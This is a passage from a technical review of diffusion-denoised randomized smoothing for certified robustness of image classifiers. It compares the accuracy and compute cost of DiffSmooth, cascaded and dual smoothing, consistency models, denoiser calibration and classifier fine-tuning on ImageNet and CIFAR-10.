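The classifier must have been trained on images with noise of about σ′. Such a classifier does badly on denoised images because they lack the noise it was trained on. At radius 1.0, a noise-trained BEiT-large had a certified accuracy of 51.8% without a denoiser. Putting the diffusion model in front of it lowered this to 43.8%, and adding local smoothing with $m = 21$ raised it to 63.2%.

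Local smoothing without the diffusion model also lowers certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 trained with noise of 0.5, keeping the smoothing noise at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0 fell from 56.8% to 32.0% with σ′ = 0.25, and to 2.2% with σ′ = 0.5. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.56 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, both above the level the classifier was trained on. Denoising removes most of the first noise, so the second can be added without exceeding that level.

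Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the denoised image's distance from the original is below an upper bound. That bound is the noisy image's distance from the original plus two positive terms, so it can't show that denoising brings the image closer. The evidence for DiffSmooth therefore comes from the experiments.

### What the extra passes cost

With ResNet-50, denoising takes almost all of the time for an ordinary certificate, so extra classifier passes add relatively little. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, three passes per denoised image add 4% to the total, five add 8%, 11 add 19% and 21 add 38%. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier takes a larger share of the time, going from one pass to 21 raised the time from 97 to 240 seconds, a factor of 2.5.

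A large classifier also reduces the advantage. The BEiT-large rows below are estimates based on the operation counts and the 47 milliseconds per DDS sample given earlier.

| Classifier and GPU | $m = 1$ | $m = 5$ | $m = 21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, A6000 (measured) | 9.4 min | 10.1 min | 12.9 min |
| BEiT-large at 224×224, A100 | 6.2 min | 7.6 min | 12.8 min |
| BEiT-large at 512×512, A100 | 7.8 min | 15.5 min | 46 min |

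Zhang and colleagues used 224×224 images. At that resolution, five classifier passes take slightly less compute than the single 512×512 pass in the original DDS. With 21 passes, a certificate takes about 1.6 times as much compute as an original DDS certificate.

In their ablation, certified accuracy rose steadily as $m$ went from 1 to 3, 5, 11 and 21. They used 21 for their main ImageNet results but consider 5 good enough in practice.

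The choice of σ′ affects accuracy but not compute. A small σ′ is better at small radii. At large radii, a classifier trained on plain Gaussian noise does best with σ′ close to σ, while one trained on adversarial noisy images does best with σ′ at about half of σ. For BEiT-large at σ = 1.0, raising σ′ from 0.12 to 1.0 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 from 62.2% to 50.8% but raised it at radius 3.0 from 18.6% to 24.8%.

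### The comparison at equal computation

Zhang and colleagues also compared DiffSmooth with DDS "with the same computation cost". They gave each method 10,000 classifier passes per image, so DiffSmooth with $m = 5$ used only 2,000 noise samples. But that also cut the denoiser passes from 10,000 to 2,000, so DiffSmooth used far less compute than DDS. With ResNet-50 on the A6000, 2,000 samples would take about 2 minutes, compared with 9.4 minutes for DDS, and 500 samples would take about 40 seconds.

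The table shows certified accuracy (in percent) on ImageNet with BEiT-large. The times are again estimates for an A100. The second row gives results for ordinary randomized smoothing, with the noise-trained classifier and no denoiser.

| Method | Noise samples | Time | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, off-the-shelf | 10,000 | 7.8 min | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
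| Noise-trained, no denoiser | 10,000 | 20 s | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| DiffSmooth, $m = 5$ | 2,000 | 1.5 min | 83.0 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 |
| DiffSmooth, $m = 10$ | 1,000 | 55 s | 83.2 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 40.3 | 34.3 |
| DiffSmooth, $m = 20$ | 500 | 37 s | 83.4 | 75.0 | 59.6 | 40.3 | 31.9 |

DiffSmooth matched or beat DDS at every radius using one-thirteenth to one-fifth of the GPU time. With ResNet-50, the gains were larger at most radii. At radius 1.0, for example, certified accuracy rose from 33.0% to 42.4% with 2,000 samples, although it fell by 2 points at radius 0.

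Using fewer samples limits the certifiable radius. The maximum is 2.7σ with 2,000 samples, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 2.2σ with 500, so a radius of 1.5 can't be certified at σ = 0.5 and requires σ = 1.0. This helps explain why DiffSmooth reached only about 40% certified accuracy at that radius with these smaller sample counts, compared with 53.0% with 10,000 samples, $m = 21$ and σ = 0.5.

DDS is also not the only relevant baseline, because DiffSmooth starts from a noise-trained classifier. A user who has one can drop the denoiser altogether and get about the same accuracy as DDS in 20 seconds. Against this baseline, DiffSmooth with 2,000 samples takes about 4.6 times as long and gains 5.4 points at radius 0.5 and 8.2 at radius 1.0. Its gains of 1.7 and 2.9 points at radii 1.5 and 2.0 are about the size of the sampling error for 500 images. (Its scores at those two radii are also not possible on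 exactly 500 images, where each image counts for 0.2 points, so that run probably covered a different number.)

The training takes fairly little compute. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BEiT-large for 30 epochs on ImageNet images with added noise, separately for noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. A training step takes roughly three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, so training for one noise level needs about as much compute as 480 DDS certificates, or 63 A100-hours. Anyone who plans to certify thousands of images would soon save that much compute by using fewer noise samples. Like other methods that need training, this one can't be used on classifiers behind a paid interface.

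### Why a single noise level is a compromise

The table above makes every method look better than any single system a user could deploy. Each column uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so the DDS row combines σ = 0.25 for small radii with σ = 1.0 for large ones. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, point out that no classifier achieves this combined curve, because the curve assumes the user knows in advance which σ suits each image.

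A real system with one σ has to trade accuracy at small radii against certification at large radii. In Jeong and Shin's ImageNet tests, DDS at σ = 0.25 certified 78.8% of images at radius 0 but none at radius 1.0. At σ = 1.0, it certified 12.6% at radius 2.0, but its accuracy at radius 0 was only 30.6%.

Images differ in how much noise they can withstand. On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin found that pictures of ships tend to keep a correct majority at much higher noise levels than pictures of other classes, possibly because the sea in the background is a strong clue. Choosing σ separately for each image would help, but it can easily invalidate the certificate. The smoothing theorem compares $x$ and $x+\delta$ under the same noise. If σ depends on the image, an attacker's perturbation might change σ too, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about the label at $x+\delta$.

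*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes drawbacks in three earlier methods that vary σ between images. Two of them, from 2021 and 2022, store the regions around earlier test images and reuse a region's σ for any new image that falls inside it. The answer for one image therefore depends on which images came before it, and the system can't process images in parallel. The third method, also from 2022, doesn't need this memory but lets σ vary so little between images that the benefit is small.

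### Cascaded smoothing

Jeong and Shin's method tries a fixed list of noise levels in order, starting with the highest. With levels of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, it first runs DDS at σ = 1.0. If the whole confidence interval for one label's share of the votes lies above one half, the method returns that label and stops. Otherwise it repeats the test with new noise samples at σ = 0.5 and, if that also fails, at σ = 0.25. If no label passes the test at any level, the method abstains.

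Starting at the highest noise level lets the method try to certify a large radius for each image before falling back on a lower noise level, where the classifier is more accurate. The method requires no training and uses the same diffusion model at every level.

An image that stops at the first level gets the ordinary radius. For an image that stops later, the certificate also has to rule out an attack on the levels it passed through. At those levels no label had a majority, but a small perturbation might push a wrong label over one half, and the method would then stop early with that label. Suppose that the method stops at level $k$ with label A. The corrected radius is

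$$R = \min\left\{\sigma_k\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),\; \min_{j,\,c}\; \sigma_j\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_{j,c})\right\}$$

where $j$ runs over the higher noise levels, $c$ runs over all labels other than A, and $p_{j,c}$ is an upper bound on the share of votes for $c$ at level $j$. The second term is the shortest perturbation that could give a wrong label a majority at a higher level. A perturbation that gives A a majority there does no damage, since the method still returns A.

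For example, suppose an image stops at σ = 0.25 with 99% of the votes for A, which would normally give a radius of 0.58. At σ = 1.0, no wrong label had more than 20% of the votes, so an attacker would need a perturbation of at least 0.84 to give a wrong label a majority. But at σ = 0.5, one wrong label had 40%, and a perturbation of 0.13 could be enough to raise its share to half. The certified radius is therefore 0.13, the smallest of the three.

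The threshold of one half can be changed, and Jeong and Shin tested higher values on CIFAR-10. Raising it to 0.6 increased certified accuracy at radius 0 from 81.1% to 83.9% but lowered it at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%. The printed radius formula is correct only for a threshold of one half. With a higher threshold $p_0$, the label's probability has to stay above $p_0$ for the method to keep stopping at the same noise level, so the first term should be $\sigma_k(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_0))$. If the experiments used the printed formula, the results for higher thresholds are too optimistic.

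### The cost and results of cascading

Each level needs its own noise samples and denoiser passes, so certifying an image with up to three levels takes between one and three times the compute of ordinary DDS. On the CIFAR-10 test set the average was about 1.5 times. Jeong and Shin don't give an average for ImageNet, but their accuracies imply that it is at most about 2.0 times, or 16 minutes per certificate on an A100 with the original DDS networks. At least 30.6% of images get a majority at σ = 1.0, and at least 65.8% get one at σ = 0.5, so at most about 69% of images need a second level and 34% a third. Images that need all three levels take the longest, and these include the images on which the method finally abstains.

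The ImageNet tests used the same diffusion model as DDS, 10,000 noise samples per level, and a ViT-B/16 classifier that labels 85.2% of clean images correctly. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Noise levels | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
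| 0.5, then 0.25 | 75.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 0 |
| 1.0, then 0.5, then 0.25 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |

The two-level cascade has the best trade-off between accuracy and compute. It is 9.2 points more accurate than σ = 0.5 at radius 0 and about equal at the other radii. By the same reasoning, it takes at most about 1.34 times the compute.

Adding σ = 1.0 at the top is harder to justify. Compared with σ = 0.5 alone, the three-level cascade makes certificates possible at radius 2.0 but loses 9.8 points at radius 0.5 and 12.0 at radius 1.0. One reason is that the method stops at the first level with a majority, even if a lower level would give a larger radius. If an image's top class gets 60% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the certified radius is 0.25, although the same class might have received 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5, which would give a radius of 1.16.

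The apparent gain at radius 2.0, from 12.6% to 14.6%, can't come from cascading. Only σ = 1.0 can certify that radius with 10,000 samples, and the cascade works the same way as ordinary DDS at that noise level. The difference must come from chance or from some other change in the test, so other gaps of about 2 points in the table also mean little.

Cascading also increases the number of confident mistakes, because a wrong label can win a majority at each level. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, ordinary DDS failed to reach a majority on 43.8% of images and confidently mislabeled 7.6%. The cascade reduced the first figure to 5.0% but raised the second to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model to reduce such mistakes, which raises the three-level cascade's accuracy at radius 0 from 69.0% to 72.5%.

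Sharing one denoiser and one classifier across noise levels seems to help. Jeong and Shin built a CIFAR-10 cascade from classifiers trained separately for each noise level, and its accuracy at radius 0 was 70.7%, compared with 80.5% for DDS. The gap was much smaller at σ = 0.25 alone (87.0% and 89.5%). A cascade depends on its classifiers agreeing about an image, and separately trained classifiers are more likely to disagree.

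When the cascade abstains on an image, a user could return the ordinary classifier's label. Jeong and Shin tested this with 100 noise samples per noise level. Accuracy on ImageNet was 82.6% with three levels, compared with 77.2% for DDS at σ = 1.0 with the same fallback. But the fallback labels have no guarantee, and an attacker who can force an abstention then only has to fool the unprotected classifier.

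### A second smoothed model that chooses the noise level

The cascade picks the highest noise level that works, which often doesn't give the largest radius. Sun and colleagues instead train a second network, the variance estimator, to predict the best σ for each image. On ImageNet, the estimator is a ResNet-50 that chooses between 0.5 and 1.0, and DDS then classifies the image at the chosen level.

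Suppose the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 for an image and DDS then certifies a radius of 1.2. If a perturbation of size 0.3 can make the estimator choose σ = 1.0 instead, DDS will use a different noise level and may return a different label, so the radius of 1.2 is not guaranteed. The choice of σ therefore needs its own certificate. Sun and colleagues obtain one by smoothing the estimator too. They add noise of standard deviation 1.0 to the image, denoise it, run the estimator and count the votes for each σ, as if the noise levels were class labels.

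This gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the chosen σ stays the same. The classifier's certificate gives a radius $R_c$ within which the label stays the same at that σ. Both hold at any distance below the smaller of the two, so the final radius is

$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c)$$

Each of the two certificates is allowed a failure probability of 0.0005, which keeps the total at 0.001. The split barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one of Sun and colleagues' examples with 100,000 noise samples at σ = 1.0. The estimator's noise has to be at least as large as the highest σ it can choose. Otherwise $R_\sigma$ would have a lower maximum than $R_c$ and would limit the final radius.

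The dual method takes two full sets of noise samples for every certificate. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 samples per set on an RTX 4090, Sun and colleagues measured 22.6 seconds per image for this method, compared with 14.1 for ordinary DDS and an average of 20.2 for the three-level cascade. The dual method takes the same time for every image, while the cascade can take up to 42.2 seconds.

The overhead on ImageNet is probably higher than the 60% on CIFAR-10. The estimator is small, but it needs 10,000 denoiser passes of its own. By operation count, this adds about 76% to the original DDS set-up, for a total of nearly 14 minutes per certificate on an A100. It would add about 95% if BEiT-large ran at 224×224. When the estimator chooses σ = 1.0, the classifier could reuse the images already denoised for the estimator, because the proof doesn't require the two sets of noise samples to be independent.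 The second stage would then need only classifier passes.

### Training the estimator, and what it gains

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first had to find the best σ for each training image, so they ran DDS on the whole ImageNet training set at every candidate σ. They used only 100 noise samples per image at each σ, but with about 1.28 million images and at least two candidates, that comes to more than 250 million samples, roughly the number needed for 25,000 certificates. This step took 128 GPUs about 42 hours, or about 5,400 GPU-hours. Training the estimator took another 504 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning the classifier took fewer than 6. Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that a fifth of the training images would have been enough.

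The soft training labels spread the target over all noise levels according to the radius each one gives. The estimator therefore learns to avoid choices that lose a lot of radius, with less emphasis on distinguishing near ties. A second training term rewards choosing the same noise level for different noisy copies of an image, which increases $R_\sigma$.

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over the cascade of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. In percentage points these are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8. The full results, with BEiT-large as the classifier, show a less favourable picture:

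| Method | Noise levels | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| DDS | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, off-the-shelf classifier | 0.5 or 1.0 | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 1.0, then 0.5 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

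Off-the-shelf DDS at σ = 0.5 scores higher than the fine-tuned dual method at every radius up to 1.5, with a little over half the compute per image and no training. The dual method is better only at radius 2.0, where DDS at σ = 0.5 can't certify anything, but the cascade and DDS at σ = 1.0 both beat it there. The dual method makes sense for a user who needs one system for the whole range of radii and cares most about the middle of it. A user who knows which radius matters is better off with a single σ chosen for that radius.

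Part of the loss comes from the minimum in the radius formula. An image can have a large $R_c$ and still get a small certificate because the estimator, which works from a very noisy image, has low confidence in its choice of σ. Adding candidate noise levels can make this worse. On CIFAR-10, adding 0.75 to the candidates 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 lowered certified accuracy at every radius tested, for example from 41.3% to 35.0% at radius 0.5.

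The dual method also allows a different classifier at each noise level, since the proof requires only that the choice of level stays constant. Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one classifier for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. Replacing both with stronger ones improved the combined system. Using more classifiers doesn't increase the number of passes per image, because only the chosen one runs.

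## Training once to make each prediction cheaper

DDS requires no training, but it runs every noise sample through a diffusion model, which does about three quarters of the arithmetic. Training a classifier that needs no denoiser saves the most time. In one test, it cut the time to certify an ImageNet image from 232 seconds to 6. Methods that keep the diffusion model leave the time per noise sample almost unchanged, but they raise certified accuracy, which a user can trade for fewer noise samples.

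### Why a small dedicated denoiser is not an easy substitute

A user who certifies at a single σ does not need a network that handles 1,000 noise levels. A smaller network trained only for that σ might save compute, but it would probably be less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 test by Carlini and colleagues described earlier, a diffusion model trained only at σ = 0.5 gave 60.1% accuracy at that noise level, against 72.3% for one trained on the full range. The test did not vary the size of the network, and shrinking it would probably lower accuracy further.

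One plausible explanation is that a network learns different things from different noise levels. Light noise hides only fine texture, while heavy noise hides everything except large shapes. A network that trains on both has to learn how the large shapes fit together with the smaller details visible under light noise, and knowledge of both is useful at σ = 0.5.

Results with older denoisers are consistent with this. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and, with a ResNet-50 classifier, certified 14% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0. Zhang and colleagues certified 33% at that radius using a diffusion model followed by a ResNet-50. The two setups differ in more than the denoiser, but details of the classifier are unlikely to explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

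A small denoiser trained on the full range of noise could still work, but that means training a new diffusion model. It could save at most the denoiser's share of each certificate, about 6 of the 7.8 minutes on an A100. A training run of 10,000 A100-hours would therefore take at least 100,000 certificates to save as much compute as it used.

### Consistency models

*Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the diffusion model with a consistency model, aiming to get the image quality of multi-step denoising without the extra passes. Like one-shot DDS, it uses one denoiser pass per noise sample, so the two methods need about the same compute to run when their networks are the same size.

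A consistency model builds on the deterministic sampler described earlier, which follows a fixed path from a noisy image to a clean one. Every point on that path leads to the same clean image. Training starts from a trained diffusion model and teaches a new network to return the clean image directly from any point on the path.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a data set of two one-pixel images, with values 1 and −1. Suppose that both are equally common and that noise of standard deviation $t$ has turned one of them into the value $y$. One-shot denoising estimates the average of the possible originals, which works out to

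$$\hat{x} = \tanh\left(\frac{y}{t^2}\right)$$

For $t = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, the result is 0.46, which is not close to either image. The deterministic path cannot cross zero, so the consistency model returns exactly 1, but a classifier that divides the line at zero gives both outputs the same label. The sharper output helps only if the classifier handles in-between images badly, as classifiers trained on sharp photographs may.

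The consistency model can also turn a noisy image of a dog into a sharp image of a cat, because its training only requires the outputs to look like real images as a group. Li and colleagues therefore add a second training stage, in which they add noise to training images, run the consistency model on them and train it to reduce the difference between its output and the original. They measure the difference with LPIPS, a score that compares two images by the internal activations of an image-recognition network. Minimising ordinary pixel differences instead brought almost no gain in certified accuracy.

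The table gives their certified accuracy, in percent, on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 noise samples and a vision transformer as the classifier. EDM is the diffusion model that the consistency model learned from.

| Denoiser | Passes | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS diffusion model, one-shot | 1 | 87.6 | 73.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| EDM, one-shot | 1 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
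| EDM, deterministic sampler | several | 89.6 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Consistency model | 1 | 90.4 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 1 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |

The consistency model matched the multi-step sampler with a single pass, as designed. The fine-tuned version scored about 5 points higher on average than the DDS diffusion model. About 2 of those points come from EDM, which beat the DDS model even when used in one shot. The remaining 3 are close to the sampling error for 500 images, but all the methods were probably tested on the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than it would be with separate samples.

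Li and colleagues also prove that the chance of the denoised image lying farther than $r$ from the original is at most the average distance divided by $r$. This is Markov's inequality, which applies equally to every denoiser, so the case for consistency models depends on the measurements.

The only other benchmark was ImageNet-64, a version with 64×64-pixel images, so no test covers ImageNet at its standard resolution. Li and colleagues certified 100 ImageNet-64 images at noise levels of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. At radius 0, certified accuracy rose from 53% with one-shot denoising to 61% with the consistency model and 69% after fine-tuning. At radius 0.25, it rose from 15% to 19% and then 21%. Enlarging an image from 64×64 to 224×224 multiplies the norm of the same visible change by about 3.5, so a radius of 0.25 on ImageNet-64 corresponds to roughly 0.9 on standard ImageNet.

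The only public consistency model for ImageNet-64 needed the image's label as an input, so Li and colleagues trained it for another 120,000 steps to work without one. They judged that training at 256×256 would take more resources than they had. A user with only an off-the-shelf ImageNet diffusion model would therefore need a large training run before computing the first certificate, and nobody has measured the gain at 256×256.

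### Calibrating the diffusion model

Adjusting an existing diffusion model takes less training. Jeong and Shin do this in the second part of their method, diffusion calibration. It targets cases where the denoiser turns many noisy copies of an image into the same wrong object, for instance because of the background. Such errors give a wrong label a confident majority, which does more harm in their cascade than an abstention.

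Calibration keeps the diffusion model's ordinary training loss and adds two terms that depend on a fixed classifier:

- If the classifier labels the denoised image correctly, or has no confidence above one half in any label, training moves its confidences toward the right answer. The penalty is the squared difference between the confidences and the correct label.
- If two noisy copies of an image both end up with the same wrong label, training leaves one prediction alone and pushes the other toward an even spread over all labels.

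The second term makes the denoiser's mistakes vary from one noisy copy to the next, so they no longer add up to a majority.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, calibration raised certified accuracy from 48.6% to 52.6% at radius 0 and from 21.9% to 24.9% at radius 1.0. The ImageNet results are only for cascades. For the cascade with noise levels of 0.5 and 0.25, the gains were 1.6 points at radius 0, 2.0 at radius 0.5, 0.8 at radius 1.0 and 0.2 at radius 1.5. Calibration updates all 552 million parameters of the denoiser. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) list its training compute as 32 GPU-days, or 768 GPU-hours, in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. That is a lot of compute for gains of this size, and calibration doesn't make certification any faster.

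The main advantage of calibration is flexibility. One calibrated denoiser works at every noise level, whereas the best classifier for each σ must be trained and held in memory separately. The denoiser can also be used with a classifier available only through a paid API, although calibrating it requires another classifier whose weights are accessible. To test whether the benefit transfers between classifiers, Li and colleagues calibrated a CIFAR-10 denoiser with a Wide-ResNet and then used it with a vision transformer. Certified accuracy was 1.6 to 3.4 points higher than with the uncalibrated DDS model.

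### The shift between clean and denoised images

The other option is to leave the denoiser's errors alone and train the classifier to cope with them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* explains where the errors come from. Putting the equation for the noisy image into the one-shot formula gives

$$\hat{x} = x + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\,\left(z - \hat{z}\right)$$

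The denoised image differs from the original by the error in the predicted noise times the noise level on the diffusion model's scale, which is 0.5 at σ = 0.25 and 2 at σ = 1.0. The same prediction error therefore distorts the image four times as much at σ = 1.0. In the paper's measurements on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew steadily with σ, both in Euclidean length and in LPIPS.

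When a classifier is trained on clean photographs, its training data contains no distortions of this kind. This mismatch between training and test inputs, called covariate shift, lowers $p_A$ and therefore the certified radius, even for images that still show the right object.

### Fine-tuning on denoised images

The simplest remedy is to train the classifier on denoised images like those it will receive. Each training step adds fresh noise to a photograph, denoises it once and trains the classifier to give the correct label. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with the full DDS set-up, certified accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.3% at radius 0.25, from 63.0% to 65.5% at 0.5 and from 32.1% to 35.5% at 1.0. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

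On ImageNet, the denoiser takes up much of the training time. Each training epoch runs it once on each of the 1.28 million images, the same number of runs as 128 certificates require. At the A100 speed estimated earlier, this takes about 13 GPU-hours per epoch, excluding the classifier's own computation. Saving and reusing the denoised images would avoid most of this, but the classifier would then train on fewer noise patterns.

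### Training against the denoiser's errors

Random noise seldom produces the denoiser's worst mistakes, so ordinary fine-tuning gives the classifier little practice on them. The covariate-shift paper searches for them on purpose. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw random noise, add it to the image and denoise the result.
2. Calculate how a small change in the noise would raise the classifier's error, working backward through both the classifier and the denoiser.
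3. Change the noise in that direction and denoise the image again.
4. Train the classifier on the new denoised image.

This resembles adversarial training, except that the search changes the noise before denoising, not the photograph. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat, but the ImageNet experiments used them only once. Working backward through a frozen network takes about as much arithmetic as running it forward, so one round of the search roughly triples the denoising work, to about 38 A100-hours for each pass over the training images. The search also needs more memory because the software must keep the denoiser's intermediate values for the backward calculation.

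The classifier was the base version of BEiT-v2, with 87 million parameters. The next table compares its results with those for BEiT-large from the original DDS paper. Each entry is the certified accuracy, in percent, at the best noise level for that radius. All rows use the same diffusion model and 10,000 noise samples, with one denoiser pass and one classifier pass per sample.

| Classifier | Training for DDS | Test images | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
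|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-large, 305 million | None | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| BEiT-v2 base, 87 million | None | 100 | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| BEiT-v2 base, 87 million | Denoised images | 100 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| BEiT-v2 base, 87 million | Denoiser's worst errors | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Ordinary fine-tuning added 5 to 9 points, and searching for bad noise added another 1 to 7. A score on 100 images has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the gain from the search is uncertain at any single radius. The gain is positive at every radius in the table, but these results are not independent because the same images count at several radii. Repeating the test on 1,000 images would measure the gain much more precisely, and would take about 100 A100-hours for each classifier and noise level.

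At radius 1.0 and above, the off-the-shelf BEiT-v2 base also scored within 2 points of the much larger BEiT-large. It scored lower at radius 0.5, partly because it was not tested at σ = 0.25. Other small classifiers do much worse. For example, the 87-million-parameter transformer in Jeong and Shin's tests certified only 38.6% at radius 1.0 with the same denoiser and σ = 0.5. It is therefore worth trying several published classifiers before training one.

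The paper also reports the average certified radius, but its figures are not comparable with those in other work because they appear to be averages over only the correctly classified images. For off-the-shelf DDS at σ = 0.5, the reported average is 1.250. The largest radius possible with 10,000 samples is 1.60, and only 73% of the images were classified correctly, so the average over all images cannot exceed 1.17.

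### Leaving out images that have lost their content

At high noise, some denoised images no longer show the original object. Fine-tuning on every image therefore teaches the classifier to label some convincing pictures of one class as another. Jang and colleagues call these images hallucinated and try to exclude them from training.

They treat a denoised image as hallucinated if the classifier mislabels it. For each photograph, they produce several denoised copies (two on ImageNet) and train only on those the classifier labels correctly. If it mislabels all of them, they keep the copy with the highest score for the right label so that training can start. They repeat this selection at every step, and it should improve as the classifier adapts to denoised images.

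A second loss term applies only to photographs whose copies all get the correct label. For each of their denoised images, the method searches for the small change that shifts the classifier's prediction most. It then trains the classifier to resist the change with the largest effect.

CIFAR-10 experiments at σ = 1.0 show what each part contributes:

| Training | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 |
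|---|---|---|---|
| All denoised images, no second term | 54.4 | 39.3 | 17.3 |
| All denoised images, with second term | 52.4 | 40.4 | 21.9 |
| Selected images, with second term | 48.1 | 40.6 | 23.7 |
| Selected images, second term on every photograph | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 |

The method improves results at large radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Applying the second term to every photograph reduces the classifier's accuracy to nearly the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, evidently because training hard on images that no longer show the right object is worse than not training on them.

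For ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, less than 30% of BEiT-large's 305 million. They trained only 0.9 million of them, using LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and learns small corrections to them. The denoiser is the standard 552-million-parameter model. On 1,000 images with 10,000 noise samples, certified accuracy was:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
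|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.1 | 71.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.0 | 69.3 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 66.2 | 60.7 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 30.7 |

The best results are 0.8 points higher than those of DDS with BEiT-large at radius 0.5, 5.8 higher at 1.0, 8.3 at 1.5 and 9.9 at 2.0. The last three gaps are well above the sampling error for 1,000 images, but they can't be attributed to the new training alone because the classifiers also differ in size, design and pretraining. The CIFAR-10 experiments isolate the effect of training by using the same classifier and denoiser as DDS. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 32.1% with the off-the-shelf classifier, 35.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% with Jang and colleagues' method.

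ImageNet training took about 51 hours on four A6000 GPUs, or 204 GPU-hours, for one noise level. Most of that time probably went to the denoiser. Training for five epochs with two denoised copies of each image requires 12.8 million denoiser passes, which would take about 197 hours at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured on the same type of GPU. This would also explain why LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by 99% but the training time by only 25%, since the images still have to go through the denoiser.

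The smaller classifier makes certification only slightly faster. It does about 55 billion multiply–accumulates per pass at 384×384 pixels, compared with 362 billion for BEiT-large at 512×512. But the denoiser is unchanged, so the total compute per noise sample falls by about 21%, which would cut the time per certificate from 7.8 to 6.2 minutes on an A100.

Jang and colleagues' own certificates took about 4 minutes each on eight RTX 3090s. If the eight GPUs shared the work on each image, a certificate took about 32 GPU-minutes, over three times as long as Zhang and colleagues' A6000 needed with a ResNet-50. Slower 32-bit arithmetic could explain the difference. If each GPU instead certified a separate image in 4 minutes, it would have needed to perform about 98 trillion operations per second, which is more than an RTX 3090 normally reaches.

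### Removing the denoiser

The time per certificate can't fall far while the method includes a diffusion model. A classifier trained on noisy images doesn't need one, and the noise-trained BEiT-large from the previous section reached about the same certified accuracy as DDS while taking 20 seconds per certificate. Two other methods also change the pretraining, so that a smaller network learns to handle noisy images before it learns any labels.

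Wu and colleagues proposed denoising masked autoencoders in 2022. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into an internal description, and a decoder, which turns the description back into an image. Pretraining adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, hides some of the image's patches, and optimizes both parts to reconstruct the original image. Filling in a hidden patch requires the encoder to capture what the rest of the image shows from its noisy pixels. Fine-tuning with labels then turns the encoder into the base classifier, and the decoder is no longer needed.

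Each noise sample then needs one classifier pass and no denoiser pass. The base-size model has about 87 million parameters, a tenth of the total in DDS's two networks. Wu and colleagues report that its certified accuracy is competitive with DDS's or better. A large version with about 300 million parameters did better still and set a record on ImageNet at the time. At 224×224 pixels, a base-size transformer does about 18 billion multiply–accumulates per pass, about one-eightieth of the arithmetic for a DDS noise sample. The large version does about one-twenty-fourth.

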